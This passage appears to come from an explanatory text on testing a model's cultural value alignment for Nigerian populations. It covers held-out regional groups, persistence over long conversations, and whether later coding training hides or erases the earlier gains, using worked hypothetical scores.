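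To test generalisation across populations, the developer can leave a group out of training, such as people in Nigeria's mostly Muslim north, and measure the gain for that group. As the unseen-group tests described earlier show, the left-out group should differ from those in training, and the score should count only questions on which groups disagree. A gain in the south alone would mean the model had learned the values of only some Nigerians. A similar gain in both regions would be more encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the model can tell northerners from southerners.

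The developer can test whether the alignment lasts over time in two ways. The first is to repeat the questions late in a long conversation in which the user disagrees with the model, without restating any values in the prompt. The second is to train the model on code and measure the original 12-point gain again. Suppose it has fallen to 4 points. The developer then gives this model 50 of the old Nigerian examples, and gives the same 50 to a copy that had the coding training but not the regional training. If the first model gains 7 points and the copy gains 2, the coding update had hidden part of the earlier learning without erasing it. If both gain 2, the update probably erased that part, and the developer will have to repeat the regional training after every update.
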